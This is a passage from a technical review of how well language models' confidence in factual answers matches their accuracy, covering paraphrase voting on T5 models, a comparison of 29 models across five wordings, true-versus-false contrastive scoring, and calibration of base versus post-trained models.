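A program generates 29 reworded versions of each question. Eight replace words with synonyms from two standard sources. Twenty come from translating the question into French, Russian, German, Spanish or Japanese and back, and one drops common words such as "is". The program gives priority to translations with a high round-trip probability, but no step checks whether a reworded question keeps its original meaning.

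The models are four sizes of T5 that answer questions from memory, two sizes of FLAN-T5, and T0_3B, a relative of T5 trained on many tasks written as prompts. For each version of a question, a model returns ten candidate answers with their probabilities. The program adds up the probabilities of identical answers and chooses the answer y with the highest total:

score(y) = Σ P(y | version i)

The confidence is the winning answer's share of the total score. Suppose one version of the question gives Princeton 0.30 and Berlin 0.15, and another gives Princeton 0.10 and Berlin 0.20. The totals are 0.40 for Princeton and 0.35 for Berlin, so Princeton wins with a confidence of 0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53.

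### Better confidence, mixed accuracy

With the original wording alone, the models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, especially T5-3B and T5-11B. Combining the thirty versions made high-confidence answers right more often. In an earlier version of the paper, combining also raised the share of T5-11B's answers that were right among those that met strict confidence thresholds.

The comparison is weakened by measuring confidence differently on each side. Confidence is the winning answer's share when thirty versions of the question are combined, but with one version it is the model's own score for its answer, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. If the researchers rescaled by dividing every score by the highest one, that step alone would have made the original wording look more overconfident. Applying the share formula to the ten candidate answers for the original wording would have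 separated the effect of the rewordings from the effect of the formula. The paper also shows calibration only as a plot, without an ECE, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

Adding a single random rewording to the original question lowered accuracy sharply, and accuracy levelled off at 20 to 30 versions. With all 30, T5-Small, T5-3B and T0_3B were more accurate than with the original wording alone, while T5-Large, T5-11B and both FLAN-T5 models were less accurate.

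The earlier version of the paper gives the gains and losses for two models, as shares of all questions:

| Original wording → thirty versions | T5-Small | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 7.1% | 28% |
| Right → wrong | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong → right | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong → wrong | 89% | 66% |

Combining reworded questions corrected just under 3% of the wrong answers from both T5-Small and T5-11B. It also made 18% of T5-Small's right answers wrong, compared with only 12% of T5-11B's. T5-11B's accuracy still fell from about 32% to 30%, because it had more than three times as many right answers to lose, while T5-Small's rose from 8.7% to 9.6%. A weak model can therefore gain from rewordings that would harm a stronger one. Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because T5-3B improved and the smaller T5-Large got worse.

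### A burial question in thirty versions

One of the questions that T5-11B lost asks where the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer is buried. The correct answer is Heidelberg, and the original wording produces it. Among the thirty versions, four lead to "Heidelberg" and seven to "Erlangen, Germany", which wins. Here are some of them:

| Version of the question | Copies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | 4 | Heidelberg |
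| Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | 3 | Erlangen, Germany |
| Where was Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | 1 | in the Munich Waldfriedhof |
| Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer inhumed? | 1 | Erlangen |
| Where is Hans-George Gadmer buried? | 1 | Basel |
| Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried? | 1 | in Bonn |
| Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer swallow? | 1 | the throat |

Some reworded questions change the meaning or the person's name, and others are ungrammatical. The four versions translated into Japanese and back begin "Where are the goodly places?" and produce answers such as "Mount of Olives". Kamoda and colleagues conclude that poor paraphrases are the main reason accuracy falls.

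The full list suggests a second reason, which is that the right answer depended on one exact wording. All four "Heidelberg" answers come from the same sentence, because three of the translations returned the original unchanged. "Where is", "Where's" and "Where was" are all good English and ask for the same fact, yet they lead to three different cities. A perfect filter for grammar and meaning would have kept all three, so better paraphrases might not have helped.

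*Hallucination-R1* (2026) examines a similar case by measuring, at each layer, how strongly a model favours the first token of the right answer over that of a wrong one. The preference for the right answer grows in the later layers when the model is given the original question, but shifts to the wrong answer when it is given a paraphrase.

Exact string matching can lower accuracy further, both when the program combines the answers and when it grades the result. Here it counts "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as different answers, though merging them would only have widened the wrong answer's lead from 7–4 to 9–4. The researchers relaxed the rule only for FLAN-T5, ignoring capitalization because the model sometimes wrote "africa" for "Africa".

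The same question also shows how calibration can improve while accuracy falls. Only 7 of the 30 top answers (23%) are "Erlangen, Germany". The confidence depends on the summed probabilities, but it was probably low too. Combining the rewordings replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but the low confidence gives the user good reason not to trust it.

### How accuracy and calibration error can fall together

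Suppose every question has two possible answers. The original wording is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 1, so its ECE is 0.30. The tester adds two paraphrases that are each right 50% of the time, independently of each other and of the original. The majority is right if at least two of the three are right:

0.7 × (1 − 0.5²) + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60

The tester uses the share of votes as the confidence. On 25% of the questions all three answers agree, so the confidence is 1, and the accuracy is 70%. On the other 75% the vote is two to one, so the confidence is 0.67, and the accuracy is 57%. The ECE is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15.

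Adding two paraphrases with coin-flip answers halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy by ten points. These answers contain no information about the correct answer, and they improve calibration only because they often disagree with an overconfident answer to the original question.

The table compares the majority vote with two rules that keep the original answer.

| Answer | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
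|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | always 1 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Majority | share of votes | 60% | 0.15 | 0.267 |
| Original | share of votes for it | 70% | 0.18 | 0.267 |
| Original | always 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.210 |

A tester who looks only at ECE would report the majority answer instead of the original answer, with confidence based on the same votes in both cases. This would improve ECE by 0.03 but lower accuracy by ten points. The two rules have equal Brier scores because a probability of 0.67 for one answer means a probability of 0.33 for the other, whichever the tester reports. The method in the last row requires labelled questions but no paraphrases.

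Voting across paraphrases can improve accuracy even if the model answers the paraphrases less accurately than the original question. In this example, where the errors are independent, the vote matches the original's 70% accuracy when accuracy on each paraphrase is about 60%, and reaches 74% when it is 65%.

Yang and colleagues' results on multiple-choice science questions show the same pattern in a real model. The table gives their figures for Mistral 7B, which answered either the original question, with its confidence assumed to be 1, or ten versions reworded with synonyms. The Brier score is the sum of the squared errors over all the answer options.

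| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.2% → 61.9% | 0.258 → 0.120 | 0.517 → 0.512 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.6% → 75.3% | 0.134 → 0.045 | 0.269 → 0.297 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.5% → 55.2% | 0.345 → 0.105 | 0.690 → 0.592 |

ECE falls by more than half on every dataset, while accuracy drops by 10 to 12 points. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and accuracy, clearly improves only on OpenBookQA and gets worse on ARC-Easy. The baseline is also easy to beat because it assumes a confidence of 1, which isn't necessary. Using the model's own probabilities for the original question gave a Brier score of 0.503 on ARC-Challenge, slightly better than the 0.512 from rewording with synonyms.

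The researchers suspect that some rewordings destroyed the original meaning. In one example, the question is which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the right option is saliva in the mouth. Mistral's longer version adds that the change happens "through enzyme secretion", which points towards the wrong option "Enzymes in the stomach".

Voting can lower accuracy even when the question's wording stays the same, because it amplifies whichever answer is already most common. If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent tries is right 68% of the time, but if the model is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this with repeated answers to 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for a small Qwen model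 and on 66% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for the Qwen model and from 27% to 31% for the Llama model, because accuracy improved a lot on a few problems.

### Better paraphrases

Kamoda and colleagues tried to fix the paraphrases in two ways. They removed the relation "follows", which covers numbers (2 follows 1), months and Olympic Games, and is hard to reword with one method. They also had OpenAI's GPT-3 write the paraphrases. Combining the versions then improved the accuracy of every T5 model except T5-11B, which still lost accuracy. That loss fits the suspicion that poor paraphrases are only part of the problem. Their plot shows results only with both changes applied, so it doesn't show which of them turned T5-Large's loss into a gain.

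*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) better isolates the effect of paraphrase quality. Llama 3.1 70B wrote two sets of paraphrases for HotpotQA questions, one with access to the correct answer and one without. A smaller Llama model then answered the paraphrased questions using retrieved documents.

| Questions | Exact match | Lenient match |
|---|---|---|
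| Original | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Paraphrased with the answer in view | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| Paraphrased without it | 27.4% | 35.4% |

Without access to the answer, the writer turned a question about someone's nationality into one about their "ethnic background", to which "American" is no longer the obvious reply. So even a much stronger paraphraser than Kamoda and colleagues' program can change a question's meaning. Lenient matching reduces the accuracy loss from 9.6 points to 6.6, which suggests that some paraphrases changed only the form of the answer.

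This remedy requires already knowing the answer, so a tester can use it but someone asking a question to learn the answer can't. A paraphrase written with the answer in mind could also hint at it, although the researchers saw no paraphrase that contained the answer itself.

Short questions are especially hard to reword. *RoParQ* (2025), a dataset of paraphrased questions, excludes all questions under ten words because small changes easily alter their meaning. The Gadamer question and "Where did Albert Einstein die?" each have five words. Tests of single facts therefore consist largely of questions that *RoParQ* would exclude.

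A filter can remove bad paraphrases after they are generated. *Say It Another Way* (2025) keeps only those that pass three automatic checks and uses the original wording if none does, but it warns that the checks make mistakes. *Same Question, Different Answers* uses a stricter procedure. It discards paraphrases that share too many words with the original, has a language model check that both ask for the same information, and keeps a pair only if a separate program finds that each implies the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the result in 92% to 98% of cases.

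Even with these paraphrases, majority voting did not improve factual accuracy. On SimpleQA it lowered accuracy for ten of thirteen models, left two unchanged and raised one by 0.1 points. Most of the losses were below 1.5 points, but GPT-4o fell from 19.8% to 16.3%. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 38%, although the voted result differed from the original on 14% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose for four models and fell for seven.

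These figures may understate what voting can do, because the vote is over grades rather than answers. Suppose five wordings of a question produce the correct answer, Princeton, twice and Berlin, Zurich and Bern once each. Voting over answers would give Princeton, but voting over grades gives "incorrect" by three to two. Refusals also affect the result, because "not attempted" is a third grade and can win the vote.

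In another method from the same paper for combining wordings, the model writes its own paraphrases and then gives one answer with all of them in view. On part of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers this way. But while GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It mostly stopped declining to answer, and the share of its answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%.

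*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) reports the best recent result for rewording, from tests on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. On six benchmarks with 400 questions each, voting over paraphrases raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Haiku, by an average of 1.8 points (95% interval 0.9 to 2.7). Voting over repeated answers to the original wording raised it by 0.9 points, so roughly half of the improvement came from the rewording. Random typos made the answers disagree on more questions than paraphrases did (38% against 27%) but raised accuracy by only 1.2 points, so disagreement alone is a poor sign that a rewording is useful.

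The gain was smaller for stronger models. On a multilingual version of MMLU, paraphrases raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the strongest. The gain for Opus amounts to one question out of 400, and typos lowered its accuracy by 1.25 points. These benchmarks mix academic knowledge with mathematics, images and film reviews, and the models reason in writing before they answer, so the results are weak evidence about recalling a single fact from a five-word question. Kozodoi and colleagues also warn against reading the votes as calibrated confidence, because voting can amplify confident errors.

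### Weighted paraphrases

A tester can keep doubtful paraphrases but give them less weight, as SPUQ does. One rule in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* sets the weight to 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of the paraphrase and of the question it received. The weight is 1 at distance 0 and 0.25 at distance 3. The paper contrasts this with a worst-case rule that scores each option by its least favourable paraphrase, so a single bad paraphrase can spoil the result.

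Weighting rewordings by their similarity to the original question would give almost no weight to "Where are the goodly places?", which changes the meaning. It would probably barely reduce the weight of "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", which is almost identical to the original, so it would not help when a model responds differently because of a contraction.

With labelled data, the tester can take a more direct approach and learn which kinds of rewording to trust. The evidence for this comes from images. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) found that altered images turned many correct predictions into incorrect ones even when overall accuracy rose. Learned weights gave consistently better results than existing ways of combining the predictions. Applied to the thirty versions, such a method might give no weight to translations through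 Japanese.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) weights each answer's vote by the confidence the model states with it. On eight classification tasks, this beat plain voting over 16 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, and confidence scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. All 16 answers came from the same prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a model states lower confidence when a paraphrase has misled it.

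### Keeping the original answer

The surest way to protect accuracy is to keep the answer to the original question and use the rewordings only to set its confidence. *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation* (2020) does this for images. The classifier keeps the class it chose for the original picture, and the altered versions affect only the confidence in that class. For the Gadamer question, the answer would stay "Heidelberg". If the tester simply counted top answers, the confidence would be 4/30, or 13%. That is far too low for a correct answer, but the user still sees the right answer.

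*Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) chooses its weights so that accuracy cannot fall, and in most cases reports better calibration than other corrections applied to image models after training. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) learns a weight for each alteration and then blends the result with the original prediction, so the altered images can change that prediction but don't do so easily.

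The evidence for language models is less direct. The classifier that Zhang, Gong and Choi trained on reworded texts and the comparison across five models by Hamidieh and colleagues both leave the original answer unchanged. But the first study measured the classifier's accuracy and the second measured AUROC, so neither shows how well calibrated simple agreement with the original answer would be on factual questions.

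Keeping the original answer also loses every correction. When asked which continent Para District is on, T5-11B first answered "Africa", and the combined versions corrected this to "South America". Under this rule, the user would see "Africa" with low confidence. By the earlier paper's figures, keeping T5-11B's original answers would prevent errors on 3.7% of the questions and lose corrections on 1.9%, a clear improvement over combining the answers. For T5-Small, it would prevent errors on 1.6% and lose corrections on 2.5%.

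A tester can find out which case applies by comparing both rules on questions with known answers. The difference between the rules should reach two standard errors after about 700 questions with T5-11B and about 2,000 with T5-Small.

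## Comparisons of many models on the same facts

The experiments so far kept the model fixed and changed its input. A comparison of models instead gives every model the same facts in the same wordings, so differences in calibration come from the models or from how the tester turns their scores into confidences.

Kissling and colleagues compared 29 open models on the same 7,731 facts. The models range from BERT, with 109 million parameters, to Gemma 3, with 12 billion. The facts cover 60 relations, such as place of death. Each relation has five wordings, three that already existed and two that ChatGPT wrote. For each wording, the model's answer is the candidate answer that makes the sentence most probable. Fourteen relations have 60 candidates each, and the others have fewer.

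### Five confidences for one fact

Suppose the first wording of the Einstein fact gives Princeton a probability of 0.7, Berlin 0.2 and Zurich 0.1. Two other wordings also favour Princeton, with 0.8 and 0.6, and the last two favour Berlin, with 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers define five confidences:

- **Base** is the top candidate's probability under one wording, here 0.7.
- **Margin** is the gap between the top two candidates under one wording, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.
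- **Entropy** takes in the whole list and is high when most of the probability sits on a few candidates.
- **Agreement** is the share of the five wordings that produce the answer, here 0.6 for Princeton.
- **Average** adds up the base confidences of the wordings that produce the answer and divides by five, which gives Princeton (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.42.

This average is lower than the linear pool described earlier because it counts the two wordings that favour Berlin as zero, even if each still gives Princeton 0.3. The linear pool would include those probabilities and give 0.54.

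The method also has to choose one answer from the responses to the five wordings. The version with the lowest errors chooses the answer the model gave with the *least* base confidence. Here that is Berlin, with an average of (0.5 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.18. This rule probably picks many wrong answers, but it suits a calibration score because it gives them low confidence. A model that is always wrong with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, and a wrong answer at 0.18 adds only 0.03 to the Brier total.

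### One wording compared with five

The table shows the adaptive calibration error for seven of the models. OPT is a family of models that Meta released in 2022, and XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual model related to BERT.

| Model | Accuracy | Base | Margin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 13.5% | 0.559 | 0.412 | 0.249 |
| BERT base | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 0.295 | 0.157 | 0.100 |
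| OPT-125M | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| OPT-1.3B | 31.0% | 0.207 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| OPT-6.7B | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

With one wording, all seven models are overconfident. Averaging over five wordings makes OPT-6.7B almost perfectly calibrated and halves BERT's error, though BERT's confidence is still off by 22 points.

The odd rule for choosing the answer hardly matters for OPT-6.7B, which has an error of 0.029 if the most frequent answer is chosen instead. BERT's error is then 0.298 rather than 0.218, so about a third of its improvement depends on the rule. Even these errors are slightly too low, because facts without a winning answer count as having no error.

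The margin needs only one wording, yet it halved the average error of the ten older left-to-right models, from 0.213 to 0.107. For Llama 3.1 8B, the margin did best of all. The entropy confidence had a lower adaptive error than the average for most masked models. But the margin isn't a probability. If two candidates tie at 0.5, the margin is 0, although a calibrated model would be right half the time. Because the margin can never exceed the base confidence, it helps only where that confidence is too high. In one of the paper's comparisons, the margin did worse than the base confidence for the newer models.

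### Masked and left-to-right models

Masked models were more overconfident than left-to-right models, which predict each token from the ones before it, even when accuracy was the same. BERT base and GPT-2 medium both got about 18% of the facts right, but their base errors were 0.454 and 0.249. If both were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidences were roughly 64% and 43%. In all five pairs that Kissling and colleagues matched on accuracy, the left-to-right model had the better Brier score with both the margin and the average.

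The researchers think masked models are overconfident mainly because of how they are scored. A left-to-right model gives each sentence one well-defined probability, but a masked model doesn't, so a program hides each token in turn, has the model predict it from the rest, and multiplies the probabilities. This could inflate confidence. For example, if Princeton and Berlin are equally common words, but Princeton is four times as likely in a sentence about Einstein's death, the model favors Princeton by 4 to 1 when the city is hidden. When "Einstein" is hidden, the name is also four times as likely beside Princeton as beside Berlin. Multiplying the two ratios gives 16 to 1, which raises the confidence in Princeton from the correct 0.80 to 0.94.

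Double counting can't be the whole explanation, because BERT was overconfident in an older test without it. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) introduced the BELIEF tests and MyriadLAMA, a dataset with 100 wordings for each of 41 relations. In these tests, BERT's confidence is the probability of its top word for the blank. The paper calculates overconfidence in ten bins but keeps the sign of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so the result is the same as mean confidence minus accuracy.

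By this measure, BERT base was overconfident by 22 points and BERT large by 21. A version of BERT large whose training hid whole words instead of pieces of words was overconfident by only 10. The two large models differ only in that respect, so comparing them is close to a controlled experiment on the training objective.

For left-to-right models, Zhao and colleagues drew 100 samples per prompt and measured confidence as the share that matched the model's main answer. With four worked examples in the prompt, the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 were underconfident by 7 to 11 points, while post-trained versions of Llama 2 were overconfident by 10 to 20 points. Part of the underconfidence may come from questions with several right answers, such as which instrument John Lennon could play, since MyriadLAMA has about 1.4 accepted answers per question.

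Base models can therefore look overconfident when a tester rescales their scores over a list of candidate answers and underconfident when the tester samples free answers, so a claim that a model is overconfident means little unless it names the method.

### Why agreement alone did badly

Agreement among the five wordings did poorly in the main comparison. For OPT-6.7B, its Brier score was 0.191, compared with 0.110 for the average. The base confidence from a single wording scored 0.187, so adding four wordings and only counting votes brought no benefit.

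Other researchers have had better results with agreement among sampled answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are well calibrated when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), agreement among samples tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

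The main difference is probably what the tester counts. In the comparison of 29 models, the tester counts the top candidate under each wording as one full vote. If Berlin has a probability of 0.4 under all five wordings and no other candidate has more than 0.1, Berlin gets all five votes and the agreement is 1, although sampling would produce Berlin only about 40% of the time. Voting measures how stable the top candidate is, but not how probable it is.

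Having only five votes makes this worse. The chosen answer always has at least one vote, so its confidence can't be below 0.2. GPT-2 gets only 13% of the facts right, so its agreement would be too high even at 0.2 for every fact. Small models also repeat errors, and a model that gives French as everyone's native language has perfect agreement even when it is wrong.

Kissling and colleagues score agreement only by the Brier score, whereas much of the favourable evidence on rewording, such as the twelve-answer experiment by Cox and colleagues, uses AUROC, which ignores whether confidence is too high overall. Agreement may still have ranked the answers reasonably well in the study by Kissling and colleagues.

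Agreement across samples does not guarantee a correct answer either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples for 77% of the test entries, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. These questions require reasoning as well as recall, so the rates may differ for simple facts.

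### Longer lists of answers

To measure the effect of list length, Kissling and colleagues drew shorter lists at random from the 60 candidates of the fourteen long relations. Confidence and accuracy both fell as the list grew. In GPT-2 medium, confidence fell faster, so the calibration error shrank. In BERT base, accuracy fell faster, and the error rose before levelling off at 15 to 20 candidates. The other left-to-right models behaved much like GPT-2 medium, and the other masked models much like BERT base. Longer lists therefore reduce the error for most of the 29 models, but not for the masked ones.

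Results on a second dataset, Wiki-FACTOR, fit this. On its four-option items, the ten older left-to-right models had an average base error of 0.475, more than twice their 0.213 on the main test. The gap disappears when the lists of options are about equally long. With five options on the main test, GPT-2 large was right 49% of the time with an error of 0.33, and OPT-6.7B had the same accuracy on Wiki-FACTOR with an error of 0.32. Gemma 7B's Wiki-FACTOR result looks wrong, however, because it got only 16.5% of the items right, when guessing would give 25% and the smaller Gemma 2B scored 40%.

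The order of the listed options can also reveal the answer. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the right option came first in all 817 items of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. A model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. Scoring whole sentences, as in the main comparison, avoids this problem but still requires a list of options. Chatbot users don't supply one, and Kissling and colleagues warn that their error values are unlikely to carry over to such settings.

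### "Possibly" and "certainly"

People write "possibly" when they are less sure of a claim. A model that has learned this should spread its probability more evenly over the candidates in "Balach Marri possibly died in ___" than in the same sentence without the word, and less evenly after "certainly". Since the models are overconfident, "possibly" should reduce the calibration error.

Kissling and colleagues report this experiment for 16 of the models. The words had the expected effects in only four: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, OPT-6.7B and the much smaller RoBERTa base. In those four, "possibly" lowered calibration error by 0.003 to 0.014, and "certainly" raised it by 0.016 to 0.032. Averaged over all 16 models, "possibly" raised the error by 0.006 and "certainly" raised it by 0.021. The changes from "possibly" are small and reported without error bars, so they are weak evidence that even the larger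 models respond to the word's meaning.

Percentages worked worse. Starting the sentence with "I'm 0% confident that" ought to reduce overconfidence more than "I'm 100% confident that", but it raised the average calibration error by 0.029, compared with 0.023 for "100%". The phrases also disrupted recall. Gemma 7B's accuracy fell by 15 points when the sentence began with "I'm 25% confident". Some of the rise in calibration error may be due to these extra wrong answers.

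### Size, accuracy and calibration

Larger models were better calibrated, but mostly because they were right more often. From OPT-125M to OPT-6.7B, accuracy rose by 27 points and the base calibration error fell from 0.299 to 0.154. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, mean confidence rose from about 45% to about 58%, which is less than the rise in accuracy.

The pattern is clearer for stated confidence. Shen tested eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, regardless of its accuracy.

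| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 12B, science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, science | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |

The larger Gemma model's accuracy is 64 points higher than the smaller one's, and its ECE is 62 points lower. The AUROC stays near 0.5, so the larger model's confidence is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B's confidence looks well calibrated on the science questions, but on the harder test its accuracy drops by 19 points and its ECE rises by 17. If a model's confidence doesn't change with difficulty, a low ECE on easy questions gives users little evidence that it will be well calibrated on hard ones.

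*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) holds accuracy constant by comparing three models only on questions where they agree. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and all three models are right 54% of the time. Their Brier scores get worse as size increases from 8 to 14 billion parameters. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a question on which several models share an error may be unusually misleading. Still, the result fits the view that the usual advantage of larger models comes from their accuracy.

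*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of models, 80 in all, with up to 671 billion parameters. It also used MMLU-Pro, and compared token probabilities, stated percentages and hedging words such as "probably", which a second model converted into numbers. Larger models usually did better here too, with some clear exceptions. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was about 15 points less accurate, yet its confidence estimates were among the best by all three methods. Accuracy therefore explains much of the pattern among small models, but a more accurate model doesn't always have better confidence estimates.

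Tao and colleagues also found that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well in knowledge subjects, such as law and history, than in reasoning subjects, such as mathematics and physics, where the AUROC was over 10% higher. When models expressed confidence in hedging words, their ECE and AUROC were almost uncorrelated, so ranking models by one gives little idea of their ranking by the other.

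None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of size, because larger models often have more or better training data, and newer families differ from older ones in many other ways. The 29 models in the main comparison belong to about ten families, so they provide far fewer than 29 independent observations. Even the largest is small by current standards. Rankings may also depend on the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested 15 small models with five prompt variants each and reports that conclusions about reliability can change with the evaluation method.

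### Scoring one claim under two conditions

The probability of a sentence depends on how common its words are as well as on whether it is true. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove the first influence by scoring each claim twice. The model first reads "The following statement is factually true:" and the program records the log-probability of the claim that follows. The program then does the same with "false" in place of "true". If true and false claims are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

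confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E)), where E = log P(claim | "true") − log P(claim | "false")

Suppose the claim "Einstein died in Princeton" has a log-probability of −20 after "true" and −22 after "false". Then E is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. If "Princeton" were a rarer word, both log-probabilities might be lower by 3, but E would still be 2. Any other error that changes both log-probabilities by the same amount also cancels.

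The researchers turn this into a bound. Each log-probability differs from its ideal value by some error. If the two errors have the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and the tester knows the share of true claims, then

calibration error ≤ (σ / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

The error here is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.35 for uncorrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9. With σ = 10, even a correlation of 0.9 gives a bound of 1.1, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The bound explains why cancellation should help, but the size of the benefit has to be measured.

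To find out, Srey and colleagues tested twelve models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. They used about 6,000 claims, translated into eight languages. Either score alone had an ECE of 0.29 and an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63. Their difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had an ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.69, and the formula above reduced the ECE further, to 0.115. Four of the languages show what lies behind that average:

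| Language | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 0.231 | 0.778 |
| German | 0.121 | 0.240 | 0.708 |
| Thai | 0.064 | 0.246 | 0.601 |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 0.248 | 0.581 |

The ECE is lowest in Hindi and Thai, the two languages where the models are worst at telling true claims from false ones. About half of the claims are true, so always reporting 0.5 would give an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. The Hindi and Thai results are close to those values. The method pushes confidences towards 0.5 by dividing E by the number of tokens. For an eight-token claim, an E of 2 becomes 0.25, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.56.

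The method's mean ECE of 0.115 was the lowest of the ten compared, mainly because of its results in Hindi and Thai. A simpler method based on the probability of the claim alone had a lower ECE in the other six languages, though its AUROC was much worse (0.57 on average).

Confidences that stay near the overall share of true claims can't show which claims to believe, and they lose their calibration when that share changes. When the researchers varied the share of false claims from 10% to 90%, the ECE rose to as much as 0.4 at the extremes. Entering the correct share in the formula reduced the ECE to as little as 0.04 and left the AUROC unchanged.

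The models may have the facts despite their weak results in Hindi. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B to move its E for each Hindi claim towards its E for the English translation, without telling it which claims were true. On Hindi claims not seen in training, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. The model could evidently judge many of these claims in English before it could do so in Hindi. At least some of the Hindi errors were therefore failures to recall facts that the model had stored, which Calderon and colleagues call "lost keys".

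## Calibration after post-training and in current models

People who ask a chatbot a factual question are using a post-trained model and usually can't see its token probabilities. Much of the early evidence of good calibration came from base models, tested by developers who had full access to them.

### Base models with lettered options

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the options of each multiple-choice question with letters, such as (A), (B) and (C), and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. In this format the larger models were well calibrated on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, on MMLU, and even on TruthfulQA. Calibration almost always improved with size, and it improved further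 when the prompt included five worked examples.

Calibration depends a great deal on the multiple-choice format. Each option's letter is a single token, so probability isn't split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington", and the model sees every option before it chooses. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply lowered accuracy on MMLU and made calibration worse, because even the largest model was biased against that option. It could compare concrete answers but was bad at noticing when all of them were wrong, an ability people rely on when they ask open questions.

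Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG-Bench tasks. In Shen's small post-trained models, however, ECE fell by almost one percentage point for each point that accuracy rose. This is probably because those models stated nearly the same high confidence for everything, whereas the probabilities from Kadavath's base models changed with the difficulty of the task.

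For open questions, the researchers used the P(True) method, in which the model answers a question and then judges its own answer as true or false. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Results on short-answer questions improved further when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

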